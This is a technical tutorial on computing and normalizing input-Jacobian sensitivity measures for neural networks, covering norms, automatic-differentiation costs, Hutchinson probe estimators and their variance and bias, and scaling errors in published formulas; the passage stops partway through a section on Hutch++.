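# Computing and Normalizing Input-Jacobian Sensitivity Measures for Large Neural Networks

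## The input Jacobian, its norms and the cost of computing it

The input Jacobian of a neural network is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, evaluated at one input point. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes as one input changes, so the size of the matrix measures how sensitive the network is to small changes in its input. Researchers use that size to compare trained models, to predict how well a model will do on new data, to assess how easily a small disturbance can alter a prediction, and as a penalty term during training. For a large network, the matrix can have hundreds of millions of entries, so people usually estimate its size without computing every entry. Besides the network itself, the result depends on which output is differentiated, the units of the input, and several other choices, so two published figures are comparable only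 if those choices match.

The standard case is a classifier, a network that receives $d$ numbers (the pixel values of a picture, say) and returns $C$ scores, one for each class it can assign. The raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$ are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}.$$

One can differentiate the logits or the probabilities. In what follows $J$ is the Jacobian of the logits unless the text names another output. It has $C$ rows and $d$ columns, with entries $J_{ij} = \partial z_i / \partial x_j$, and it describes the network near $x$ to first order:

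$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + J\delta + O(\|\delta\|^2).$$

### A two-by-three example

Take a "network" with three inputs and two logits that is small enough to differentiate by hand:

$$z_1 = 3x_1 + x_2^2 + 2x_3, \qquad z_2 = x_1^2 + 3x_2 - 2x_3.$$

At the point $x = (1, 1, 0.5)$ the logits are 5 and 3, and the Jacobian is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2x_2 & 2 \\ 2x_1 & 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 3 & -2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

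The singular values of $J$ are the factors by which it stretches its principal input directions. They are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, which here has 17 on the diagonal and 8 off it. Its eigenvalues are $17 + 8 = 25$ and $17 - 8 = 9$, so the singular values are 5 and 3. $J$ stretches $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, an equal step in the first two inputs, by a factor of 5, and $(1, -1, 4)/\sqrt{18}$ by a factor of 3. It maps a third direction, $(2, -2, -1)/3$, to zero, so a small step along it leaves both logits unchanged to first order. A classifier with more inputs than classes has at least $d - C$ independent directions of this kind.

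The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, $\sqrt{9+4+4+4+9+4} = \sqrt{34} \approx 5.83$. Its square is also the sum of the squared singular values, $25 + 9 = 34$. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 5.

Under the linear approximation, a step of length 0.1 along the most sensitive direction changes the logits by $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$. Evaluating the two formulas at the shifted point gives an actual change of length 0.507. The squared terms cause the difference, and they also make $J$ vary with the input. At $(0, 0, 0.5)$, the entries $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ are zero, the Frobenius norm falls to 5.10, and the spectral norm falls to 4.12. Unless the model is linear, a Jacobian norm therefore depends on the input point as well as the model.

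### What the two norms measure

The Frobenius norm gives the average response to noise. Let $\delta$ be a random disturbance whose components have mean zero, variance $\sigma^2$ and no correlation with one another. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,\|J\delta\|^2 &= \sum_i \sum_{j,k} J_{ij} J_{ik}\, \mathbb{E}[\delta_j \delta_k] \\
&= \sum_{i,j} J_{ij}^2\, \sigma^2 \\
&= \sigma^2 \|J\|_F^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

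The middle step holds because $\mathbb{E}[\delta_j \delta_k]$ is zero unless $j = k$. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) gives the same derivation for Gaussian noise, but uses $\epsilon$ for the variance rather than the standard deviation. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per input produces a mean squared change of $0.0001 \times 34 = 0.0034$, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.058.

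The spectral norm is the largest first-order response to a unit-length step in any direction. It is the relevant norm when someone chooses the disturbance deliberately. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019) note in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that its largest value over a whole domain bounds the Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of output change to input change.

The two norms constrain each other, but loosely:

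$$\|J\|_2 \le \|J\|_F \le \sqrt{\min(C, d)}\; \|J\|_2 .$$

For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the Frobenius norm can be up to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ times the spectral norm, so two models with equal Frobenius norms can differ about thirtyfold in spectral norm. The gap between the average and worst-case response to an input step is wider still, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is usually nearly orthogonal to any particular direction. A random step of length $\ell$ produces a root-mean-square response of $\ell\,\|J\|_F/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If an image classifier with 150,528 inputs has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of 5, random noise of length 1 changes the logits by about 0.026, while a deliberately chosen step of the same length can change them by 5, nearly 200 times as much.

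Neither norm measures how many directions share the sensitivity. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) examines this for image encoders, on the hypothesis that an encoder needs many independent sensitive directions to represent combinations of features. If so, sensitivity spread across many singular values is a good sign, whatever their total.

The more common reading is that a small norm marks a simple function. It rests on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest model that fits the data, and on the finding that parameter counts don't measure simplicity well in neural networks. Novak and colleagues trained 2,160 networks to perfect accuracy on the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the network that did best on new images had around ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest one able to fit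 the data. They proposed judging a function by how much it varies near the data instead. The function $x^3 \sin x$ looks more complicated than $x$, but between −0.01 and 0.01 it is practically zero. Similarly, a classifier with a small Jacobian around real images is nearly constant there. For natural images, assuming that the right answer survives small pixel changes is easier to defend than assuming that a particular number of parameters is right. In their experiments the average Jacobian norm correlated with the generalization gap, the shortfall of performance on new data against training data, and *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) still cites several works that associate low local sensitivity with good generalization. The evidence of Novak and colleagues covers only fully connected networks on image classification, and they warn against extending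 it to tasks such as weather forecasting, where robustness to small input changes may not be appropriate. The correlation also doesn't establish that lowering the norm will improve generalization. When Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, penalized the norm directly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it fell from 32.9 to 1.1, while test accuracy with the full training set rose only from 98.9% to 99.0%.

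### Multiplying by J without writing it down

Deep-learning libraries compute exact derivatives by automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each elementary operation of a program. It has two modes, and each computes the product of $J$ with a vector without forming $J$.

A Jacobian-vector product (JVP) takes an input-space vector $v$ and returns $Jv$, the rate at which the outputs change as the input moves along $v$. Forward mode computes $Jv$ while evaluating the network, by computing each intermediate value's rate of change alongside the value itself. In the example, with $v = (1, 1, 0)$, the term $3x_1$ contributes 3 to the rate of $z_1$, the term $x_2^2$ contributes $2x_2 v_2 = 2$, and $2x_3$ contributes nothing. Computing the second logit's rate the same way gives $Jv = (5, 5)$.

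A vector-Jacobian product (VJP) takes an output-space vector $u$ and returns $u^\top J$. Reverse mode, called backpropagation in neural networks, first runs the network forward and stores the intermediate values, then carries $u$ back through the operations in reverse order. With $u = (1, 0)$, it returns $(3, 2, 2)$, the gradient of the first logit.

The published cost figures differ. The documentation of JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, puts a JVP at about three times the arithmetic of a plain evaluation: one unit for the function (say $\sin x$), one for its local derivative ($\cos x$) and one for multiplying that derivative by the incoming rate of change. It gives about three for a VJP as well. *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024) puts the JVP at about two. For large networks two is probably the better guess, because most of the arithmetic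 is multiplication by weight matrices, and the local derivative of such a layer is the weight matrix itself, with nothing further to compute. The same holds for a VJP with respect to the input. (In ordinary training the backward pass costs more, since it also has to produce gradients for the weights.)

*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) quotes typical running-time factors of 1 to 3 for forward mode and 5 to 10 for reverse mode, though these depend heavily on the program. Reverse mode is slower partly because it must store and reread a record of the forward pass. Its memory use also grows with the depth of the network because of this record, whereas forward mode can discard each layer's values after computing the next layer.

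Some methods need both products. Power iteration, which finds the spectral norm, alternates between them, and older libraries often had reverse mode only. Townsend (2017), in *A new trick*, showed how to build a JVP from two VJPs. Treat $x$ as fixed and regard the first VJP as a function of its vector:

$$g(u) = J^\top u .$$

This function is linear in $u$, so its own Jacobian with respect to $u$ is the constant matrix $J^\top$. A VJP of $g$ with the vector $v$ is then

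$$v^\top J^\top = (Jv)^\top ,$$

which is the JVP. In the example, $g(u) = (3u_1 + 2u_2,\; 2u_1 + 3u_2,\; 2u_1 - 2u_2)$. Its inner product with $v = (1, 1, 0)$ is $5u_1 + 5u_2$, and differentiating that with respect to $u$ gives $(5, 5)$, as before. The value of $u$ drops out, so any placeholder will do.

Whether the double-backward trick adds computation depends on the software. In Theano, which compiles the whole calculation before running it, Townsend got the same compiled computation from the trick as from the built-in forward mode, at least on his test function. In Autograd, which traces a function as it executes, he judged the trick significantly less efficient than true forward mode. *Model-Aware Regularization for Deep Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (Amjad, Lyu and Rodrigues, 2020) still used it to penalize spectral norms during training. PyTorch's older JVP function also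 uses the trick, and the documentation now recommends the forward-mode version instead. When timing a sensitivity measurement, it helps to check which of the two functions the code calls.

### The price of the exact matrix

A JVP with a one-hot vector returns one column of $J$, so computing the full matrix takes $d$ forward sweeps. A VJP with a one-hot vector returns one row, so computing the full matrix this way takes $C$ backward sweeps. Classifiers usually have far more inputs than classes, so VJPs are the sensible choice. All $C$ backward sweeps can reuse the values stored during a single forward pass.

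ImageNet, the usual large benchmark for image classification, has 1,000 classes, and a common input size is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours:

$$224 \times 224 \times 3 = 150{,}528 \text{ inputs}, \qquad 1{,}000 \times 150{,}528 = 150{,}528{,}000 \text{ entries}.$$

At four bytes per 32-bit number, the Jacobian takes up 602 MB for one image and 38.5 GB for a batch of 64. Computing it takes 1,000 backward passes per image if done row by row, or 150,528 forward passes if done column by column.

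Memory is a smaller obstacle than the number of backward sweeps. The squared Frobenius norm is a sum over rows, so a program can compute each row, add its squares to a running total and discard it. A single accelerator can even compute the exact singular values of one image's Jacobian by storing all 602 MB of it, forming the 1,000-by-1,000 matrix $JJ^\top$ (4 MB) and taking the square roots of its eigenvalues. Exact norms for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images need 50 million backward sweeps, compared with roughly 115 million in a conventional training run of 90 passes over 1.28 million images.

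Batching vector-Jacobian products (VJPs) can save time. In an example from the JAX documentation, 128 VJPs took 70.5 milliseconds in a loop and 3.46 milliseconds in a batch. The model in that test has only three weights and a bias, so most of the loop's time was overhead. A network that already uses the hardware fully on one example will gain much less. Memory use also rises with the number of Jacobian rows computed at once, so PyTorch lets the user set that number.

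Hoffman and colleagues called computation proportional to $C$ prohibitive for ImageNet, and it is for their purpose of applying a penalty at every training step. A one-off measurement on a few hundred images requires a few hundred thousand sweeps, which is feasible for a network of moderate size. Exact values on a small sample are also the natural check on estimates from random vectors, which require less computation.

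### The choices behind a reported figure

A statement such as "the model has a Jacobian norm of 12" has a chain of six decisions behind it.

1. The output. It may be the logits, the probabilities, the loss, or something else entirely in a network that is not a classifier. Novak and colleagues used the probabilities, and report in a footnote that the logit version predicted test performance less well.
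2. The input units. Derivatives per pixel step on a scale from 0 to 1 are 255 times those on a scale from 0 to 255.
3. The data points. Along a closed path through three MNIST training images, Novak and colleagues found that the norm dropped sharply near each image. Along random paths through input space it stayed about level.
4. The norm: Frobenius, squared Frobenius or spectral.
5. The estimator. The value may be exact, or come from random vectors, power iteration or perturbed forward passes, each with its own error.
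6. The aggregation, which turns one norm per example into one number per model.

Three of the works above show how widely practice varies. The second and third columns describe training penalties computed on a mini-batch, which is the small group of examples used in one training step.

| | Novak and colleagues | Hoffman and colleagues | Amjad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | class probabilities | logits | reconstructed image |
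| Data points | test examples | training mini-batch | training mini-batch |
| Norm | Frobenius | squared Frobenius | spectral |
| Aggregation | mean | mean | maximum |

Amjad and colleagues also tried a Frobenius penalty, summing the squares over the mini-batch without dividing by its size, so the total grows with the number of examples.

The choice of how to aggregate norms across examples can by itself reverse a comparison between models. Suppose two models have the following made-up norms on the same three examples.

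| | Norms on three examples | Mean | Root mean square | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3 |
| Model B | 1, 1, 5 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 5 |

Model B is less sensitive by the mean, A is less sensitive by the maximum, and the two tie by the root mean square, since $(1 + 1 + 25)/3 = 9$. The squared root mean square equals the squared mean plus the variance across examples, so these aggregates can rank two models differently when one concentrates its sensitivity on a few inputs and the other does not. Real norms can be far more uneven than 1, 1 and 5. Novak and colleagues found misclassified test points whose probability Jacobians were many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones.

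The noise interpretation is a reason to use the root mean square. If one adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to a randomly drawn example, the expected squared change in the output is $\sigma^2$ times the mean of the squared norms. The plain mean of the norms has no equally direct meaning. The maximum suits worst-case questions, but it depends on the sample size because adding examples can raise it and cannot lower it. A maximum over 10,000 images is therefore not comparable with a maximum over 500, even for the same model.

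## Estimating the Frobenius norm with random vectors

Computing the Frobenius norm exactly takes one backward pass per class. Estimating its square can take only one, because the squared norm equals the expected squared length of $J^\top u$ for a suitable random vector $u$, called a probe vector. The estimate is correct on average for any network. The error of a single draw depends on the singular values of $J$, and for some networks the typical error is larger than the squared norm itself.

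### Hutchinson's identity

M. F. Hutchinson published the underlying method in 1989, in work on smoothing splines, as a way to estimate the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal entries). The squared Frobenius norm is a trace, since the diagonal of $JJ^\top$ holds the squared lengths of the rows of $J$. Let $u$ have $C$ components with mean square one and no correlation between them, so that $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity matrix. Then

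$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\,\|J^\top u\|^2 &= \mathbb{E}\,[u^\top J J^\top u] \\
&= \mathrm{tr}\!\left(J J^\top\, \mathbb{E}[u u^\top]\right) \\
&= \mathrm{tr}(J J^\top) = \|J\|_F^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because a single number is its own trace, and the trace of a product doesn't change when its factors are cyclically permuted. The noise formula from the previous section gives $\mathbb{E}\,\|Jv\|^2 = \|J\|_F^2$ for an input-space probe $v$ whose components are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one.

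In the two-by-three example, let each component of $u$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The probe $(1, 1)$ gives $J^\top u = (5, 5, 0)$, with squared length 50, and $(1, -1)$ gives $(1, -1, 4)$, with squared length 18. The other two probes are the negatives of these and give the same squared lengths. The average is 34, which is exactly the squared Frobenius norm, although no single probe gives that value.

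With output-side probes, the algorithm is:

1. Run the network forward on $x$ once and keep the intermediate values.
2. Draw $u$ with $C$ independent standard normal components.
3. Backpropagate the single number $u \cdot z$ to the input. Its gradient is the VJP $J^\top u$.
4. Record the squared length of that gradient.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for $k$ probes and average the recorded values.

With input-side probes:

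1. Draw $v$ with $d$ independent standard normal components.
2. Compute the JVP $Jv$.
3. Record its squared length.
4. Repeat for $k$ probes and average.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, give both versions and use the output-side one in training. Every backward pass can reuse the forward pass already needed for the training loss, whereas the PyTorch function they would call for a JVP runs the network again. They use input-side probes to measure sensitivity to directions perpendicular to the input, which output-side probes can't do, and remove each probe's component along the input before multiplying by the Jacobian.

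### How far a probe can miss

For Gaussian probes the variance takes a few lines. Rotating a Gaussian vector leaves its distribution unchanged, so $u$ can be written in the principal output directions of $J$, where its components $g_i$ are still independent standard normals. With singular values $\sigma_i$,

$$\|J^\top u\|^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 g_i^2 .$$

Each $g_i^2$ has mean 1 and variance $\mathbb{E}[g_i^4] - 1 = 3 - 1 = 2$, so the variance of the sum is $2\sum_i \sigma_i^4$. Dividing by the squared mean gives

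$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\mathrm{mean}^2} = \frac{2\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2} = \frac{2}{r}, \qquad r = \frac{\left(\sum_i \sigma_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^4}.$$

The number $r$ is the effective rank, which counts how many directions share the sensitivity. If $m$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, $r = m$. If one dominates, $r$ is close to 1. It can't exceed the smaller of $C$ and $d$. In the example it is $34^2/(625 + 81) \approx 1.64$. Averaging $k$ independent probes divides the variance by $k$, so the relative standard deviation is

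$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k\,r}} .$$

The derivation on the input side uses the same singular values, so Gaussian probes are equally noisy on both sides.

| Effective rank | 1 probe | 5 probes | 20 probes | 200 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141% | 63% | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 45% | 20% | 10% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 14% | 6.3% | 3.2% | 1.0% |

These are errors in the squared norm. When they are small, the error in the norm itself is about half as large.

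At $r = 1$ the errors are also skewed. Half of all single-probe estimates fall below 46% of the true value, and occasional estimates of several times the true value bring the average back up. An estimate from one image and one probe will therefore usually be too low.

An estimate with 10% precision takes 200 backward passes at $r = 1$ and 20 at $r = 10$. For a ten-class network, the exact answer takes only ten passes, fewer than the estimate needs even at $r = 10$, the highest value that ten classes allow. With 1,000 classes, the exact answer takes 1,000 passes, so the estimate needs fewer at either value of $r$.

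An effective rank near 1 is a realistic case. Walker and colleagues study "sparse" training sets, in which a model can change its loss on one example without changing it on the others. They prove that, if the size of the Jacobian and offset is limited at each training point, the classifier with the lowest loss has $J = c\,x^\top$ at those points, a matrix with one nonzero singular value. In a kernel classifier they trained, the effective rank moved towards 1. However, they define effective rank differently, as $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ divided by the largest $\sigma_i^2$, which gives $34/25 = 1.36$ instead of 1.64 for the two-by-three example. Their number is never larger than $r$, so using it in the error formula can overstate the error.

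A direct way to find $r$ for a particular network is to compute the exact $JJ^\top$ for each of a few images, then divide the square of its trace by the sum of its squared entries. This doesn't require computing eigenvalues.

Whether one probes from the input or output side can matter more than the number of probes. In *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) train models to predict how a robot's surroundings respond to its controls, and penalize predictions that respond too weakly. Their Jacobian holds the derivatives of the predicted state with respect to the control, and they estimate its squared norm with five Gaussian probes on the input side. In their obstacle-avoidance task, the control is a single steering rate. If it enters the model as that one number, the Jacobian has one column and $r = 1$, so five Gaussian probes have a relative error of 63%, while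 a single JVP with $v = 1$ is exact. On their physical robot, the control has three coordinates, so three JVPs would be exact.

### Signs, unit vectors and one-hot vectors

Gaussian probes are the usual choice and the easiest to analyse, but they are never the most accurate of the standard options. Part of their error comes from the probe's length, which varies between draws independently of $J$. Random sign vectors and rescaled unit vectors avoid this error because their length is always $\sqrt{C}$.

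Write $A = JJ^\top$. For random signs, every $u_i^2$ equals one, so the diagonal of $A$ contributes its exact value and only the off-diagonal entries add noise:

$$u^\top A u = \mathrm{tr}(A) + 2\sum_{i<j} A_{ij} u_i u_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var} = 2\sum_{i \ne j} A_{ij}^2 .$$

For probes on the output side, $A_{ij}$ is the inner product of the gradients of logits $i$ and $j$. Sign probes are exact when these gradients are all perpendicular to each other, and the variance of sign probes is always $2\sum_i A_{ii}^2$ lower than that of Gaussian probes.

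For unit-sphere probes, one draws a Gaussian vector, divides it by its length to get $\hat u$, and multiplies the squared result by $C$ to restore the scale. The length of a Gaussian vector is independent of its direction, and its fourth power has expectation $C(C+2)$. The Gaussian second moment, $\mathrm{tr}(A)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2)$, therefore gives

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(C\,\hat u^\top A \hat u\right) = \frac{2C}{C+2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A^2) - \frac{2}{C+2}\,\mathrm{tr}(A)^2 ,$$

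which Hoffman and colleagues obtained by integrating over all rotations. Relative to the squared mean this is $\frac{2}{C+2}\left(\frac{C}{r} - 1\right)$. It falls to zero when all $C$ singular values are equal and reaches $2(C-1)/(C+2)$ at $r = 1$. With 1,000 classes and a moderate $r$, it is practically the Gaussian $2/r$. Hoffman and colleagues speculate that a large number of classes might reduce the variance further. By their own formula that happens only if $r$ grows too, since at $r = 1$ and $C = 1{,}000$ one probe still errs by 141%.

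A fourth option is a random one-hot vector times $\sqrt{C}$, which amounts to computing the gradient of one randomly chosen logit. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, tried it as a training penalty, and it beat their baselines but did worse than Gaussian probes. A plausible reason is the estimator's variance, $C\sum_i A_{ii}^2 - \mathrm{tr}(A)^2$, which is large when a few logits account for most of the sensitivity.

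The table shows the four formulas applied to the two-by-three example and to two ten-class Jacobians that Walker and colleagues derive as optimal for sparse data. Under squared-error loss, only the correct class's row is nonzero. Under cross-entropy, the correct class's row is $\gamma\sqrt{C-1}\,x^\top$ and every other row is $-\gamma x^\top/\sqrt{C-1}$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant.

| Probe | Two-by-three example | Rank one, squared error | Rank one, cross-entropy |
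|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 111% | 141% | 141% |
| Unit sphere, times $C$ | 33% | 122% | 122% |
| Random signs | 47% | 0% | 61% |
| Random one-hot | 0% | 300% | 267% |

*Relative standard deviation of the squared norm from one output-side probe.*

With 1,000 classes, the sign-probe error in the cross-entropy case drops to about 6%, while the Gaussian error stays at 141%. This advantage depends on one row dominating. If every logit had the same gradient, the sign-probe error would also be 141%. Since sign probes are never less accurate than Gaussian probes and take the same compute, it is a little surprising that both 2026 papers use Gaussian ones.

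Unlike the Gaussian error, the sign-probe error depends on whether the probes are on the output side or the input side. In the two-by-three example, it is 47% with output-side probes and 73% with input-side probes, because the columns of $J$ overlap more than its rows.

### One probe per image

Most comparisons between models need an average over a dataset, so a poor estimate for each image can be good enough. If $N$ images have equal norms and equal effective rank $r$, and each gets its own independent probe, the estimated average squared norm has a relative error of $\sqrt{2/(Nr)}$. For the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, this error is 0.6% at $r = 1$, and the estimate takes 50,000 backward passes instead of the 50 million needed for exact values.

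Errors cancel less when the images have unequal norms. If $n_i$ is the norm for image $i$, the error is $\sqrt{2/(N_{\text{eff}}\, r)}$, where $N_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_i n_i^2)^2 / \sum_i n_i^4$. For the made-up Model B of the previous section, with norms of 1, 1 and 5, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is $27^2/627 = 1.16$, so the error is barely smaller with three images than with one.

When the images are themselves a random sample, the choice of images adds its own error. Let $T = \|J\|_F^2$ vary from image to image. With $N$ images and $k$ Gaussian probes on each,

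$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(T) + \frac{1}{k}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{2T^2}{r}\right]\right).$$

More images shrink both terms, but more probes per image shrink only the right-hand term. The table is for a budget of 20,000 passes through the network, counting forward and backward passes equally, with $r = 1$ and the standard deviation of $T$ assumed equal to its mean.

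| Method | Images | Relative error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 probe per image | 10,000 | 2.2% |
| 2 probes per image | 6,667 | 2.1% |
| 10 probes per image | 1,818 | 2.8% |
| Exact, 10 classes | 1,818 | 2.3% |
| Exact, 1,000 classes | 20 | 22% |

For the same compute, the exact method is nearly as accurate as the best random one when there are ten classes, and it also gives the correct norm for every image. With 1,000 classes, it is ten times less accurate. The standard error of the $N$ recorded values (their standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{N}$) already includes both kinds of noise, so one can report it without knowing $r$.

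The cancellation requires a fresh probe for each image. The code in Varga and colleagues' paper instead draws one Gaussian vector and applies it to the whole batch. The batch average is then $u^\top \bar{A} u$, where $\bar{A}$ is the average of $JJ^\top$ over the images, and its relative variance is $2/r$, with $r$ computed from $\bar{A}$. For ten classes, $r$ is at most 10, so the relative standard deviation is at least about 45% however large the batch. This does little harm in training because each step draws a new probe, but it would make a measurement that used one probe for a whole dataset nearly useless.

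A single backward pass can still handle a whole batch when each image has its own probe. The program sums the products $u^{(n)} \cdot z^{(n)}$ over the images and differentiates the total with respect to all the inputs. This gives a separate gradient for each image, as long as each image's logits depend only on that image. Batch normalization in training mode violates this assumption.

### The algorithm of Hoffman and colleagues

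Hoffman and colleagues built their training penalty on exactly this batched scheme. At each training step the program does the following:

1. Draw a vector of $C$ standard normal numbers for every image in the mini-batch and scale each vector to length one.
2. Take the inner product of each vector with that image's logits, and add up the products.
3. Differentiate the sum with respect to the input images.
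4. Multiply the squared length of each gradient by $C$ and average over the mini-batch, and over repetitions if there is more than one projection (their word for a probe).
5. Differentiate the result with respect to the weights, and add that gradient, suitably weighted, to the gradient of the ordinary loss.

They tested the approximation on MNIST with a small convolutional network, using mini-batches of 100 and five training runs per setting. Networks trained with one projection, three projections or the exact norm had nearly the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm. This is unsurprising given the variance formula. At $r = 1$ and with equal norms in the batch, the batch average has an error of about 12% with one projection per image and 7% with three. Training also used new probes at each of its 150,000 steps. The experiment is good evidence that training with the noisy penalty produces the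 same network as training with the exact one. However, one projection is still a poor estimate of the norm for a single image in a ten-class network.

With one projection, training took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on a single NVIDIA GP100 processor. The largest factor observed was about 2, for ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Both figures include differentiating through a derivative (step 5), which isn't needed just to measure the norm. Counted in backward passes, the saving over the exact method is tenfold for ten classes and a thousandfold for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the paper's description of it as "orders of magnitude" fits only the larger case.

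### A missing factor of C

A reader who implements the method from the formulas in that paper can get a different number from a reader who implements the algorithm. Equation 7 states the identity correctly for a unit vector $\hat v$:

$$\|J\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat v^\top J\|^2 .$$

Equation 8 then replaces the expectation by an average over $n$ sampled vectors, and the factor $C$ has disappeared:

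$$\|J\|_F^2 \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{\mu=1}^{n} \left\| \frac{\partial(\hat v^\mu \cdot z)}{\partial x} \right\|^2 .$$

As printed, the right-hand side converges to $\|J\|_F^2 / C$. The algorithm and the appendix that derives the variance both include the missing factor of $C$, so its omission here looks like a typo.

The omission recurs, however, in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (Noack, Ahern and colleagues, 2019), which cites the approximation and prints it under a square root, with unit-sphere vectors and no factor of $C$. The result is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{C}$, which is 3.2 for ten classes and 31.6 for 1,000. For the unregularized MNIST network of Hoffman and colleagues, whose norm is 32.9, the formula would give 10.4.

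If models have the same number of classes, the omission rescales all their norms equally and doesn't change their ranking. But if a ten-class model and a 1,000-class model both have a true norm of 10, the formula returns 3.16 for the ten-class model and 0.32 for the 1,000-class model, a spurious tenfold difference.

When the norm is used as a training penalty, the missing factor changes the effective penalty weight. Noack and colleagues tuned the weight for MNIST and chose 0.32. If their code follows their formula, that equals a weight of about 0.10 on the true norm. Their accuracy comparisons don't depend on the factor because they tuned the weight, but anyone who copies 0.32 into a correctly scaled implementation will regularize about three times as strongly. Hoffman and colleagues penalize the squared norm, and copying their weight into code based on equation 8 makes the penalty ten times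 too weak for ten classes.

The paper by Varga and colleagues contains the same ambiguity. One definition divides the Gaussian probe by $\sqrt{C}$, so the penalty equals $\|J\|_F^2/C$ on average, and the paper mentions this constant scaling. Another definition and the printed code omit the division, so the penalty equals $\|J\|_F^2$ on average. The two differ by a factor of ten when there are ten classes.

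Any implementation can be tested quickly on a single linear layer, where, as Varga and colleagues point out, the Jacobian is the weight matrix. With many probes, the estimator should return the sum of the squared weights. If the result is too small by a factor equal to the number of outputs, the implementation is missing that factor.

### The bias from taking a square root

Hutchinson's identity gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Frobenius norm, but the square root of that estimate is biased low. The square root compresses large values more than small ones, so averaging the roots gives a smaller result than taking the root of the average. Varga and colleagues call their quantity an unbiased estimator of the Frobenius norm, but their proof covers only the squared norm.

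At $r = 1$ a single Gaussian probe returns $\sigma_1^2 g^2$, whose root is $\sigma_1 |g|$. The expected absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, so the estimated norm is 20% too low on average. For small errors a second-order expansion gives the relative bias:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\sqrt{\hat S}}{\|J\|_F} - 1 \;\approx\; -\frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{2}{k r} = -\frac{1}{4kr},$$

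where $\hat S$ is the average of $k$ squared lengths. At $r = 1$ the exact bias falls from 20% with one probe to 8% with three and 2.5% with ten.

Because the bias depends on $r$, it doesn't cancel when one compares two models. For example, two networks might both have a true norm of 10 on every image, but the Jacobians of one have a single nonzero singular value and those of the other have ten equal nonzero ones. If we use one Gaussian probe per image and take the square root of each estimate before averaging, the average tends to 7.98 for the rank-one network and 9.75 for the other. The second network looks 22% more sensitive, and adding images reduces the noise but not this bias.

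Averaging the squared values over all probes and images, then taking one root at the end, remedies this. The result is the root-mean-square norm, which also fits the noise interpretation better. The plain mean of the norms, which Novak and colleagues report, requires an accurate norm for each image. One can compute these norms exactly on a smaller sample, or estimate them with enough probes to make the bias of $1/(4kr)$ negligible. At $r = 1$, 25 probes give a bias of 1%.

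Any other curved function of the estimate causes a similar problem. Yu and colleagues point out an example in their own method, a penalty that equals the shortfall $g - \hat S$ when the estimated squared norm $\hat S$ is below a target $g$, and zero otherwise. When the true squared norm equals the target, the penalty should be zero, but the noisy estimate falls short about half the time, and overestimates don't offset the resulting penalties. With their five probes and $r = 1$, the average penalty at that point is about $0.24\,g$, so training keeps pushing the sensitivity above the intended level.

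### Hutch++ and XTrace

Halving the error of plain probing takes four times as many probes. Two newer methods do better on a single matrix by computing the dominant part of the trace exactly and estimating only the remainder with random probes.

Meyer, Musco and colleagues introduced Hutch++ in 2021. Applied to $A = JJ^\top$, it has three stages:

1. Multiply $A$ by a few random vectors. The results lean strongly towards the directions with the largest singular values. Turn them into a set of perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $Q$.
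2. Compute the part of the trace within those directions exactly, as $\|J^\top Q\|_F^2$.
3. Draw new probes, remove their components along $Q$, and estimate the rest of the trace from them in the usual way.

For a relative error of $\varepsilon$, Hutch++ needs a number of matrix multiplications proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for plain probes. With a Jacobian, each multiplication in stage 1 requires a VJP followed by a JVP, while stages 2 and 3 need only VJPs.

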